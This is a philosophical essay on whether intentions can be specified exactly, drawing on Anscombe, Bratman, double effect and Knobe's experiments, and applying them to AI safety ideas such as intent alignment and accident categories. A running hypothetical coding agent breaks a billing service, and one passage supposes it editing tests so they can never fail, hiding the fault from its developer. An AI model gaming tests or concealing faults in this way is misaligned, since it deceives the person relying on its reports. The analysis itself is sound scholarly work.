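# Whether every agent's intentions can be specified exactly, and what this means for AI safety claims

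## What it would mean to specify an intention exactly

An intention is an agent's commitment to doing something or bringing something about. People ascribe intentions to one another to explain what someone did, predict what they will do next, and decide how much to blame them. The content of an intention is what the agent intends, as opposed to the state of intending it. A person can spend a month wishing to repair a fence and then resolve to do it, in which case her attitude changes but its content, repairing the fence, stays the same.

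Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, also talk about intentions. They ask whether a system does what its developers intend, they classify some harms as unintended, and some of them worry about what the system itself intends. Some of their claims assume that an intention has an exact content. The most general version of this assumption, which this report calls the exact-intention assumption, is that for every agent, at every level of abstraction, there is one definite and complete answer to what it intends. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a system to describe and how finely. For example, one can describe a company by its yearly strategy or by its staff's emails.

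### The test-passing agent

Suppose a software developer is working with a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits code and runs programs. Eleven tests in her project are failing, and she tells the agent to make them pass. A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. The agent traces the failures to a function that formats dates, rewrites it and runs the tests again, and all eleven pass. That night the company's billing service stops sending invoices, because it calls the same function and relied on the old format.

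The developer presumably intended the tests to pass. But she would have been annoyed if the agent had rewritten them so that they could never fail, so she probably intended more than passing tests. She never thought about the billing service. It seems odd to say that she intended it to keep running, and just as odd to say that she didn't care whether it failed.

One difficulty is that "her intention" can mean several things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, and an outcome the user would have endorsed. Here the instruction was about eleven tests, the broader goal was perhaps a release on Friday, and she expected a change to one or two files. The outage conflicts with what she would have endorsed, since she would have refused it if anyone had shown it to her beforehand, but it does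 not conflict with her instruction.

If the agent has intentions, it may have intended to change the date function as a means of passing the tests. In that case, the outage was a side effect even if the agent foresaw it, because the agent sought it neither as an end nor as a means. The company that built the agent also had intentions, but they were not about this developer or her tests. Calling the outage "unintended" is therefore incomplete without saying who did not intend it.

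### Three uses of the word, and three neighbouring notions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by distinguishing three uses of the concept of intention. The developer acts intentionally when she types her instruction. She types it with the intention of getting the tests to pass, which is her purpose in typing. The evening before, when she had decided to hand over the job but had not yet opened her laptop, she had an intention for the future. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls this kind of intention "pure" because it can exist before the agent has done anything about it.

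Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" just has three meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats finding what unites its uses as the main task of the subject. Donald Davidson at first held that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in light of what the person wants and believes, and does not refer to any state of the person. He gave this up because someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe. Most philosophers since have taken intention to be a mental state. Some followers of Anscombe instead hold that a person who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already, in a thin sense, in the process of visiting it. This disagreement bears on exactness because one can at least ask what the content of a mental state is, but if intending is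 a way of already being engaged in an action, someone who searches the agent for stored content may be looking for the wrong thing.

The choice of phrase can also change the verdict on a particular act. Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water will poison the people inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he poisons them intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. By Anscombe's own criterion, he does not poison them intentionally if his answer is "I was only doing my job", though she went on to ask whether a man can fix his intentions just by saying what they are. Saying that the test-passing agent did not break billing intentionally is therefore a different claim from saying that it did not intend to break billing.

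Intention also differs from desire. The developer may reasonably want to rewrite the whole billing system, leave at five and please her manager, even if she knows she cannot do all three. But she could not rationally intend all three, according to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that it is irrational to intend two things one believes incompatible. On his account, an intention controls conduct and resists reconsideration. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency (2026)* applies the distinction to AI agents, treating a desire as a description of a state the agent may prefer and an intention as a commitment to a course of action, which filters the options the agent goes on to consider.

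A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another, and people have preferences about many things they have no plans for. The developer has preferred a working billing service to a broken one all along, without planning anything about it. People can also form an intention without a preference, as when they choose between two options and think neither is better. A goal here means an end result without the means of reaching it. "All tests pass" is a goal, and the agent can reach it by repairing the function or by disabling the tests. An intention to pass the tests by repairing the function rules out disabling them. In machine learning, engineers often write a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step, and this rule can be perfectly exact without matching anyone's intention.

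### Five claims inside one assumption

In the form in which a safety argument could use it, the exact-intention assumption contains five claims:

1. There is a fact about what the agent intends.
2. The content of the intention is definite: it is clear-cut what would fulfil it.
3. The content settles every relevant outcome, so that each result either fits the intention or conflicts with it.
4. Descriptions of the agent at different levels of abstraction yield the same answer.
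5. Somebody can find the content out.

A later claim can fail while the earlier ones hold. Suppose the developer really does intend to get a small patch. Three changed lines would be small and three thousand would not, but eighty could go either way, so there is a fact about what she intends and its content is not definite. Now make it definite: she intends that these eleven tests, run on this machine, pass by noon. Nothing in that is fuzzy, and it leaves the billing service entirely open. (Bratman thought this the usual condition, since the plans people act on are typically partial and they fill them in as they go.)

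Even if an intention settles every outcome, including billing, observers may disagree about what the agent, as opposed to the developer, intends. One observer describes the whole system, the trained network with its instruction and tools, and concludes that it aims to pass tests. Another describes only the network and concludes that it aims to produce the kind of outputs that earned reward in training. Either answer might be definite and complete, but they conflict over any patch that passes the tests in a way that training penalised. Even where all descriptions would give the same answer, we may be unable to find out what it is. This can happen with a person too, for instance because she told nobody and has since left the firm.

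A later claim can hold even when an earlier one fails. If there is no fact about what an agent intends, the other claims have no subject. But an intention that leaves outcomes open may be very easy to discover, as when a developer truthfully answers that she had not thought about billing. Anyone objecting to the assumption therefore has to specify which claim they dispute. Because the assumption covers every agent, a single agent without a definite intention refutes it. The narrower claim that a particular agent, described in a particular way, has a definite intention could still be true, and might be enough for many practical purposes.

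### Four ways of falling short of an exact answer

When nobody can say exactly what an agent intends, the fault may be ambiguity, vagueness, indeterminacy or ignorance, and the remedies differ.

An expression is ambiguous when it has separate meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "bat", which can mean a piece of sports equipment or an animal. In the same way, "Fix the tests" can mean repairing the code or repairing the tests, and asking the developer one question settles which is meant.

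A word is vague when it has borderline cases. The same encyclopedia gives the example of "tall". Everybody agrees that a man of 200 centimetres is tall and a man of 150 centimetres is not, but there is no absolute answer for a man of 180 centimetres.

A matter is indeterminate when no fact settles it. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) treats baldness as an example. Neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs, so counting every hair on a borderline head would not settle whether the person is bald.

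Ignorance means not knowing an answer that exists, such as the number of hairs on a head that nobody has counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes ignorance from vagueness by whether further inquiry could settle the question. Most questions that look unanswerable are unanswerable only by a given means. A few can't be settled by any means, such as whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him.

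Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness amounts to indeterminacy. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary and that people just don't know where it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this view controversial because it assumes a fact of the matter about who is tall. If the epistemicists are right, vague words do not stop an intention from having a definite content, but they undermine the claim that somebody can find out what that content is.

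More evidence can settle what someone intended if the intention is merely unknown, but if it is indeterminate, somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a colleague asks the developer the next morning whether she had meant the agent to leave shared functions alone, and she says yes. She may be reporting what she intended the day before or making up her mind on the spot, and her answer sounds the same either way. Großmann argues that unless people fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome, they can afterwards describe almost any harm from AI as "unintended". He wants them to assess alignment against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

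### Where AI safety relies on intention

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This property is now usually called intent alignment, and the person or group the system acts for is called its principal. The definition refers to two intentions, what the system is trying to do and what its principal wants it to do.

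Christiano meant the definition to cover motives, not knowledge or ability. His example is an assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to give the operator what the operator wanted. An aligned system can also fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. The test-passing agent could be aligned in this sense and still take down billing, if it didn't know that the other service used the function.

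He called the definition extremely imprecise and hoped it would turn out to correspond to some more precise concept. He was unsure how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system at all. He thought it was a mistake to infer a system's motives from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans mostly do not set out to maximise it. He found "what the operator wants" even more problematic, and considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem. His definition therefore does not rest on the assumption that intentions can be specified exactly. Readers add that assumption themselves when they treat intent alignment as a property that a system either has or lacks.

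The concept of alignment is still unsettled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities (2026)* describes rival notions still in use. Under the simplest, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. This definition doesn't mention what the system is trying to do. There is also no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI (2025)* describes this as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to define intention formally the road to hell.

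The definition of an accident also depends on intention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems. In an accident, the designer "had in mind" some objective, "perhaps informally specified", and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many things a robot might damage, and it may not be feasible to list them all. The paper suggests that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". That is a fair account of what the developer wanted from the test-passing agent, but it is far from exact. *Key Concepts in AI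 Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a system "what exactly its designers would like it to do", and similarly notes that for many tasks it is hard to put the nuances of an intention into precise mathematical language.

"Unintended" in this sense refers only to the designers' intentions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) follow this usage in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* when they argue that a useful system can cause harm despite its developers' intentions, and that a catastrophe would not require the machine to have any hostile intention.

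Other work does depend on what happens inside the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm and sorts risks partly by whose intent an action violates. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system did not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. A night without invoices is far less severe than the harms the paper addresses, but the same categories can be applied to it. If the test-passing agent had no idea that billing used the date function, it made a mistake. If it knew about the dependency and went ahead anyway, the case is one of misalignment, even though the patch and the outage are the same. Applying these categories requires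 a developer's intent definite enough to be violated and a fact about what the system knew. The definition of knowledge is deliberately broad and includes a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct.

### The inference to be tested

Suppose that all five claims were true of some developer and some system. The intention would then be exact, so every possible result would be either intended or not. It would not follow that one could exclude the unintended results before the system acts.

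Even if an agent's intentions are specified exactly, excluding harm also requires someone to know what results an action would have and to be able to stop actions with the wrong results. Suppose the developer specifies an intention so completely that it forbids any interruption to billing. She still does not know that billing calls the date function, and the agent may not know it either. Großmann makes the general point that even a precisely specified intention does not remove the need for an accurate model of the world. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had earlier objected to talk of guarantees in AI safety because it conflates intentions, actions and consequences. The strength of that objection depends on how well anyone can predict consequences, which is a separate question from whether intentions are exact. An exact specification of intentions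 might do little to exclude harm, and people might be able to exclude some harms reliably without one.

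## Which descriptions of an act are intended

Every act has many true descriptions, so anyone who says what an agent intended has to choose among them. When the test-passing agent saved its patch, it edited a file, rewrote a date function, made eleven tests pass, changed the dates that every other program gets from that function, and took down billing. If the agent's intention has an exact content, that content includes some of these descriptions and excludes others, and there should be some way to tell which.

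### The man at the pump

Anscombe used the example of a man pumping poisoned water to a house to examine which descriptions of an act are intended. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, an online essay from a University of Notre Dame course, reprints the full story. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. Someone has poisoned the water in the hope that better men will take power, and he has told the man at the pump about both the poison and the hope. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. His arm also casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. Anscombe asks what this man is doing.

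Anscombe sorts the descriptions of what a man is doing by asking him "Why?", to find out his reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2009) contrasts asking why the lights went out, where the answer is a blown fuse, with asking why someone left a lecture, where the answer is that he needed more coffee. Only the second answer gives a reason for acting. If the man says he is pumping to fill the cistern, he is pumping intentionally. If he says he had no idea he was clicking out a rhythm, he is doing it, but not intentionally. Similarly, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

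Repeatedly asking "Why?" puts the intended descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and (if he has joined the plot) fills the cistern to poison the people inside. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does any of it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares the actions to nested Russian dolls. On Speaks's reading, we can say either that the man has one intention or several, one for each description.

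The test-passing agent edited the file to rewrite the function, and it rewrote the function to make the tests pass. "Breaking billing" does not appear in this order of means and ends. Suppose the agent knew that billing relied on the old format and, when asked why it broke billing, answers that it was only fixing the tests. It is then in the same position as the pump man who was only doing his job. By Anscombe's criterion, it did not break billing intentionally, even though it knew about the dependency.

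The question is a useful guide but a poor definition. Speaks describes someone who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether he has succeeded until he checks. If he succeeds, he makes ten copies intentionally without knowing at the time that he is making ten. People who deceive themselves can also act intentionally and be wrong about why. Conversely, a dizzy person may know without looking that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he is not falling intentionally. Speaks concludes that Anscombe's criterion does not distinguish intentional actions from others. He still accepts the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least one thing he believes he is doing, but this does not determine which of the remaining descriptions the agent intends.

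### One action, or several

Donald Davidson thought that many of these descriptions refer to a single action. Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which can be described as flipping the switch, turning on the light or alerting the burglar. It counts as an action because he did it intentionally under some description, such as flipping the switch.

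Other philosophers say that when John Wilkes Booth pulled a trigger and killed Abraham Lincoln, the pulling and the killing were different actions. They can point out that Lincoln died the day after Booth fired, so the killing seems to have lasted longer than the pulling. This disagreement makes little difference to whether Booth's intentions can be specified exactly. An exact specification would still have to state either which descriptions of a single action he intended it under, or which of several actions he intended.

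Joel Feinberg noticed that a description of an action can easily include its effects. If a man flips a switch and thereby alerts a burglar, we can simply say that he alerted a burglar. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can stretch an action to include its consequences or squeeze it to leave them out. We can squeeze it no further than a simple action such as raising an arm, which people do without doing anything else first.

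The accordion effect lets us describe what someone did by its consequences, whether or not he intended them. An incident report that says "the agent took down billing" could be true even if the agent had no idea that billing existed. The active verb is therefore not enough to infer a purpose.

### How finely to describe a means

How finely an intention is described matters most in ethics, because of the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual example, a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, while a tactical bomber destroys a factory, foreseeing that she will kill as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine want to condemn the first and, if the factory matters enough, permit the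 second, so they need there to be a fact about what each bomber intends.

Philippa Foot saw how easily someone could abuse the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote her story of a party of cavers whose fat leader gets stuck in the mouth of a cave with his head outside. Flood water is rising, and the others, trapped behind him, have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces or out of the way, and that his death is a foreseen consequence. Foot thought this argument ridiculous, but she also saw that anyone who rejects it has to say how close a harm must be to what a person literally aims at before it counts as part of the aim. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

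Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber. To demoralise the enemy, she needs the civilians to seem dead only until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, her plan would have worked just as well. So perhaps she doesn't intend their deaths either. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a cruder case, in which a man follows an instruction to break into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees, which is the zookeeper. Charged with murder, he argues that he intended to kill a mammal, and that it didn't matter to him that the mammal was human.

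Excuses like these are available for any harm that someone seems to use as a means. Their plan depends on some feature of the harm, and the excuse is that they intended only that feature. For example, a nephew who poisons his uncle for an inheritance needs the authorities to register a death, but he doesn't need his uncle to be dead. Such excuses work because people can intend one thing without intending another that they know will come with it, and the doctrine of double effect itself relies on this. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a defender who fires a flame-thrower at an attacker at close range. Followers of Thomas Aquinas would accept that he can intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that he will kill him. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) describes the difficulty as intentions being so fine-grained that, in nearly any situation, an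 agent need not intend harm.

Describing the means more coarsely makes the opposite mistake. Suppose we say that whoever intends an act intends everything she knows it involves. Then the terror bomber intends the deaths, as we wanted, but so does the tactical bomber, who knows just as well that her raid will cause deaths. No foreseen effect would count as a side effect, so a dentist who probes a tooth would intend the pain, and everyone who drives to work would intend to wear out their tyres.

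A coding agent could follow the same recipe. Suppose it edits the eleven tests so that they can never fail, instead of repairing the date function. Its plan requires only that the test runner report eleven passes. On a fine description, it intended to produce that report and hiding the fault from the developer was a side effect, while on a coarser one it intended to hide the fault. The developer would be furious either way, but she could say that the agent meant to deceive her only on the coarser description.

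### Proposed solutions

One answer to Bennett is that he leaves out part of the bomber's plan. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* points out that the bomber may need only the appearance of slaughter, but she still needs a way to produce it. She could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but she chose to kill civilians, so killing them is still in her plan as the means to that appearance. This seems to me right about most actual bombers, who presumably think of themselves as killing people. I am less sure that it answers a bomber who thinks as Bennett does. She could say that her means is exploding bombs among the civilians and that the explosions produce the appearance, in which case the deaths are again not part of her plan.

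Another approach is to explain what "too close" means, as FitzPatrick (2006) does in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. He is responding to Bennett's charge that people can apply the distinction so arbitrarily that it could excuse almost any harmful act. His solution is to distinguish causing something from constituting it. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes his death, because being in pieces is a way of being dead, whereas dropping a match causes a fire. So someone who intends to blow a man to pieces can't dismiss his death as a mere effect. This deals well with Foot's potholers as long as they admit that they intend to blow the man to pieces. But if they insist that they intend only to clear the hole, their aim doesn't constitute anyone's death, since a man can leave a hole alive. The solution therefore requires us to know already which description belongs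 in the plan, which was the original question.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to avoid this question. He proposed that what matters is whether the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will bring harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. The terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians because her purpose depends on it, while the tactical bomber has no use for them. We can draw this distinction without deciding whether the terror bomber intends the civilians to die or only to appear dead. Quinn's moral rationale was roughly Kantian. He argued that people who harm others in this way also presume that their victims are available for their purposes.

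Fischer and colleagues argue that the problem of closeness arises anyway. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is sitting there. Jack gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at the coffeehouse. While Sam is driving there, a drunk driver hits his car and kills him. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and wronged him slightly by lying, and Sam has come to harm as a result. By Quinn's definition, Jack belongs with the terror bomber, which is absurd.

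Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, but Sam died from driving, so Jack's agency would count as indirect. But then the terror bomber's agency would count as indirect too. Her purpose only required the civilians to seem dead, so on this reading their actual deaths were incidental. To treat the two cases differently, Quinn has to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful part of the plan, a standard he had hoped not to need. The definition also goes wrong when a terror bomber misses the school she aimed at and hits a hospital. She may get the terror she wanted, but her agency counts as indirect because she harms people she had no plan to involve.

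Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues that the content of an intentional action depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it. Anybody who understands what it is to blow a man up knows that it counts as killing him, and the potholers can't change that by describing the act differently. I find this plausible in the dynamite case. It helps less with new kinds of action. For example, it is hard to say what shared understanding there is about whether changing a date format counts as changing everything that reads the dates.

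In 2015, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless examined and rejected a number of proposed solutions to the closeness problem for the doctrine of double effect. They thought the repeated failures suggested that the problem was intractable, since one can always describe an intention finely enough to leave out the harm. They also objected to the doctrine's underlying idea that people must not aim at evil. *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) replies to them, and Stuchlik has since defended the doctrine in a book. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the best version of the objection is a dilemma that remains unsolved.

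The bomber may still have a definite intention. All these philosophers are looking for a rule that matches their moral verdicts. Someone who doesn't care about the verdicts can adopt the strict view, on which an agent intends exactly those features of an act that her plan relies on to reach its goal. This view may well give a definite answer, but it also implies that a person can blow up a school and truthfully say that she did not intend anyone's death.

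### Whether the outcome changes the verdict

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can bring about side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele had argued that they never can, while Michael Bratman allowed that they sometimes can. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested what ordinary people say. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and the environment suffers. In the second, the program helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

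Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe then ran a second experiment with 42 people to check that the result wasn't peculiar to companies and pollution. In this experiment, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill gives the same order in two versions of a story. The order sends soldiers into the line of fire in one version and moves them out of it in the other. Of the people who read the first version, 77% said he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, while 70% of those who read the second said he did not rescue them intentionally. The difference between harm and help was statistically significant in both experiments. Mele withdrew his view in response to an earlier version of the paper.

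These are small samples from one city, and the two versions of the story differ by a little more than the words "harm" and "help". After saying that the program will raise profits, the vice-president introduces the harm to the environment with "but" and the help with "and", so the chairman in the harm version hears an objection and overrides it. Lymer and Blomberg similarly object, in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action* (2019), that Knobe interpreted his results through an abstract summary of the scenario that differs significantly from what his subjects read. But the basic finding has held up well. In 2006, Knobe and Arudra Burra found the same asymmetry among Hindi speakers, and Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen found it in preschool children.

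The interpretation of the finding is much less settled. Knobe asked his subjects how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave an average of 4.8 for blame and only 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (the correlation was 0.53). He suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in how people apply "intentionally". One reading is that moral evaluation is part of the concept. In that case, people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are using the word correctly.

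On the other reading, they are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats the effect as a possible bias in how people describe actions. It imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people would say that he intended the workman's death, and would not say this of someone who diverted the same trolley to save five people, even though the death plays the same part in both plans. If the moral verdict comes first and the description follows, then nobody can use the description to justify the verdict. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered a third possibility. They accepted Knobe's findings about how people use the word but doubted that they revealed the concept, since people may say "intentionally" to convey that the chairman is to blame. (Knobe replied to them and defended the role of moral considerations.)

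The original experiments don't distinguish between these readings, because all of them predict the same answers. The correlation doesn't distinguish between them either, since people might blame the chairman because they think he acted intentionally, or think he acted intentionally because they blame him. But each reading makes it hard to specify intentions exactly. If moral evaluation is part of the concept, then two chairmen with the same plan, the same foresight and the same indifference can differ in what they do intentionally, and no description of their minds, however detailed, would show the difference. If people are biased, there may be a definite answer, but an investigator who already knows about the outage would have difficulty finding it.

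Knobe's result is only a limited objection because he asked what the chairman did intentionally, not what he intended. On Bratman's view, a runner may wear down her shoes intentionally without intending to, if none of her plans requires worn shoes, and the same may be true of the chairman.

### How people describe their own actions

We can avoid other people's biases by asking the agent what she is doing. In the 1980s, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied how people identify their own actions. Someone making a list might think of it as writing things down or as getting organised. The first describes how she is doing it and the second describes why, much as in Anscombe's order of descriptions. Vallacher and Wegner proposed that one description usually guides an action at a time. People tend to move to the higher-level description when both are available, and they return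 to a lower-level one when the action becomes difficult.

In one study, researchers gave some people coffee in ordinary cups and others in heavy, awkward ones. People with ordinary cups tended to describe what they were doing by its effects on them, such as making themselves alert, while those with awkward cups tended to describe it as swallowing or lifting a cup to their lips. The researchers also found that people who are thinking about the details of an action are more open to a new account of its purpose, and may then act on that account.

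This partly supports the idea that intentions can be specified exactly, because it suggests that an agent's own description is psychologically real and affects what she does next. But it also means that the description can change in the middle of a task without the agent changing her mind about the task. A developer who thinks "I'm getting the release out" at nine may be thinking "I'm trying to get this one test to pass" at eleven. If someone asks her at noon what she intended, she will give whichever description is foremost in her mind by then, or one that the question has suggested to her.

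### Fixing the agent's own description

A defender of exact intentions can answer much of this by giving priority to one description. On this view, an agent intends, at a stated time, whatever is in the plan that guides the action, as the plan describes it. The poison is in the pump man's plan if he has joined the plot, but not if he is only earning his wages. Oedipus's plan included striking a man at a crossroads but not striking his father. If observers who disapprove of the outcome describe the intention differently, the defender would say they are wrong about its content.

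This is a good reply, I think, as far as it goes. It can't rely on what the agent says, even silently. Speaks reports why Anscombe doubted that any inner speech could settle what someone intends: a person can always say the same words to himself as a joke. The plan has to show up in what the agent does, for instance in whether he would stop pumping if the water turned out to be clean. (Formal definitions of intention make this kind of counterfactual test precise.)

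The defender can reply that one description of the act is authoritative. This preserves the claims that there is a fact about what an agent intends and that its content is definite, but gives up the claim that descriptions at different levels agree. It is at least plausible that one description of a person's act is her own, and that this is the authoritative one. But what an AI system intends may depend on which variables an observer has put into a causal model of it, in which case no description is an obvious candidate.

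Identifying an intention with the agent's plan also means giving up the claim that the intention's content settles every outcome. A plan includes only what the agent needs, so it divides results into those it includes and those it leaves out. That division is exact, but it doesn't separate results that fit the intention from results that conflict with it. The test-passing agent's plan contains a working date function and eleven passing tests. Strictly on that description, the agent intended neither to break billing nor to keep it running.

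## Intentions that are incomplete or vague

On Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a commitment to a plan, usually a partial one, and the agent fills in the details as the time to act approaches. Such a plan can leave most outcomes open, and Bratman argued that these gaps are a large part of what makes plans useful.

### Why plans have gaps

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used this theory to design the reasoning component of an artificial agent. They started from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. If an agent worked out the best course of action afresh at every moment, its assumptions would often be false by the time it finished. An agent also can't foresee much of what will happen later in the week, so a detailed plan for Friday would mostly be wasted effort.

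In one example, a woman plans to give a lecture, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and then fetch her child from school. She hasn't decided which route to take to the bookshop, which credit card to use, or what to do between the meeting and the school run.

An incomplete plan still rules out some other plans. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't consistently plan to pay for the book in cash, but she can still plan to buy it, because she could use a card. She must decide how to pay by the time she reaches the till, or the plan will fail. Her intention therefore becomes more specific during the day without her changing her mind, so anyone who asks for its exact content has to say at what time.

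How much people leave out of their intentions also depends on their skill. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes a basketball player who knows that a jump shot requires him to stop on his left foot. He may intend only the shot and not the stop, because skilled people plan at a level of abstraction that suits their skills. A beginner might have to intend each step.

When people delegate a task, somebody else fills in the gaps. The developer who told the coding agent to make eleven tests pass left open how to do it, and the agent did it by rewriting the date function. If she had done the job herself, rewriting the function would have become part of her plan before she started typing. Because she delegated it, her plan may never have included the rewrite, though it didn't exclude it either.

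### Hitting a target without intending to

Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He uses a series of cases about a video game to reject what he calls the Simple View, which holds that someone who intentionally rewrites a function, for example, must have intended to rewrite it. If he is right, we can't always recover the missing content of an agent's intention from what she does intentionally.

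A player in a difficult game steers a missile towards a target. He doubts he will succeed, but he hits it through skill, in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, and so far we can also say that he intended to. Now suppose he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. He was trying equally hard at both, so if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2.

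Finally, suppose that the machines shut down if both missiles are about to strike, so nobody can hit both targets. The player knows this, but he plays both games to improve his chance of hitting one target, and he hits target 1. Playing both games is not irrational. But if he intended to hit each target, he had two intentions that he knew he could not fulfil together, which is irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, although he hit target 1 intentionally.

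A defender of the Simple View might say that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman thinks this would be right about someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. But his player steers one missile by watching target 1 and stops when he sees that he has hit it. The defender might instead say that the prize gives the player a good reason to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman replies that the player only needs to try to hit each target, which doesn't require an outright intention to hit it.

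This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that trying to do something is the same as acting on an intention to do it. Bratman answers that intentions drive what a person does now and also constrain what else he can plan. If the player intended outright to hit target 1, he would have to give up on target 2, but he doesn't.

It is less clear what the player does intend. Bratman mentions several possibilities, including trying to hit each target, hitting each if he can, and hitting one of the two, and does not choose between them. All of these could lead to the same hand movements, but they are fulfilled under different conditions. If the player misses both targets, he has fulfilled an intention to try but not an intention to hit one of them.

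A coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose it works on two repairs in separate copies of a project, and one of the repairs is to rewrite the date function. It knows it can merge only one, and it merges whichever passes the tests first. If it has intentions at all, it rewrote the date function intentionally, but a reader could not tell from a log of its actions whether it had intended to rewrite that function, to try both repairs, or to get one of them to work.

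### Partial intentions

Richard Holton argued that philosophers need to recognise partial intentions as well as full ones. According to the abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, a partial intention relates to a full intention much as a partial belief does to an outright belief. Suppose someone with overdue library books plans to return them, but also plans to renew them online in case the library is shut. She doesn't intend outright to do either, but while she keeps both plans, it would be irrational for her to leave both the books and her laptop at home. The plans therefore constrain what she does, as intentions should.

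Holton doubts that people have precise numerical degrees of belief. He set out to give a more realistic account of partial belief, which he then extended to intention, so partial intentions should not be thought of as percentages.

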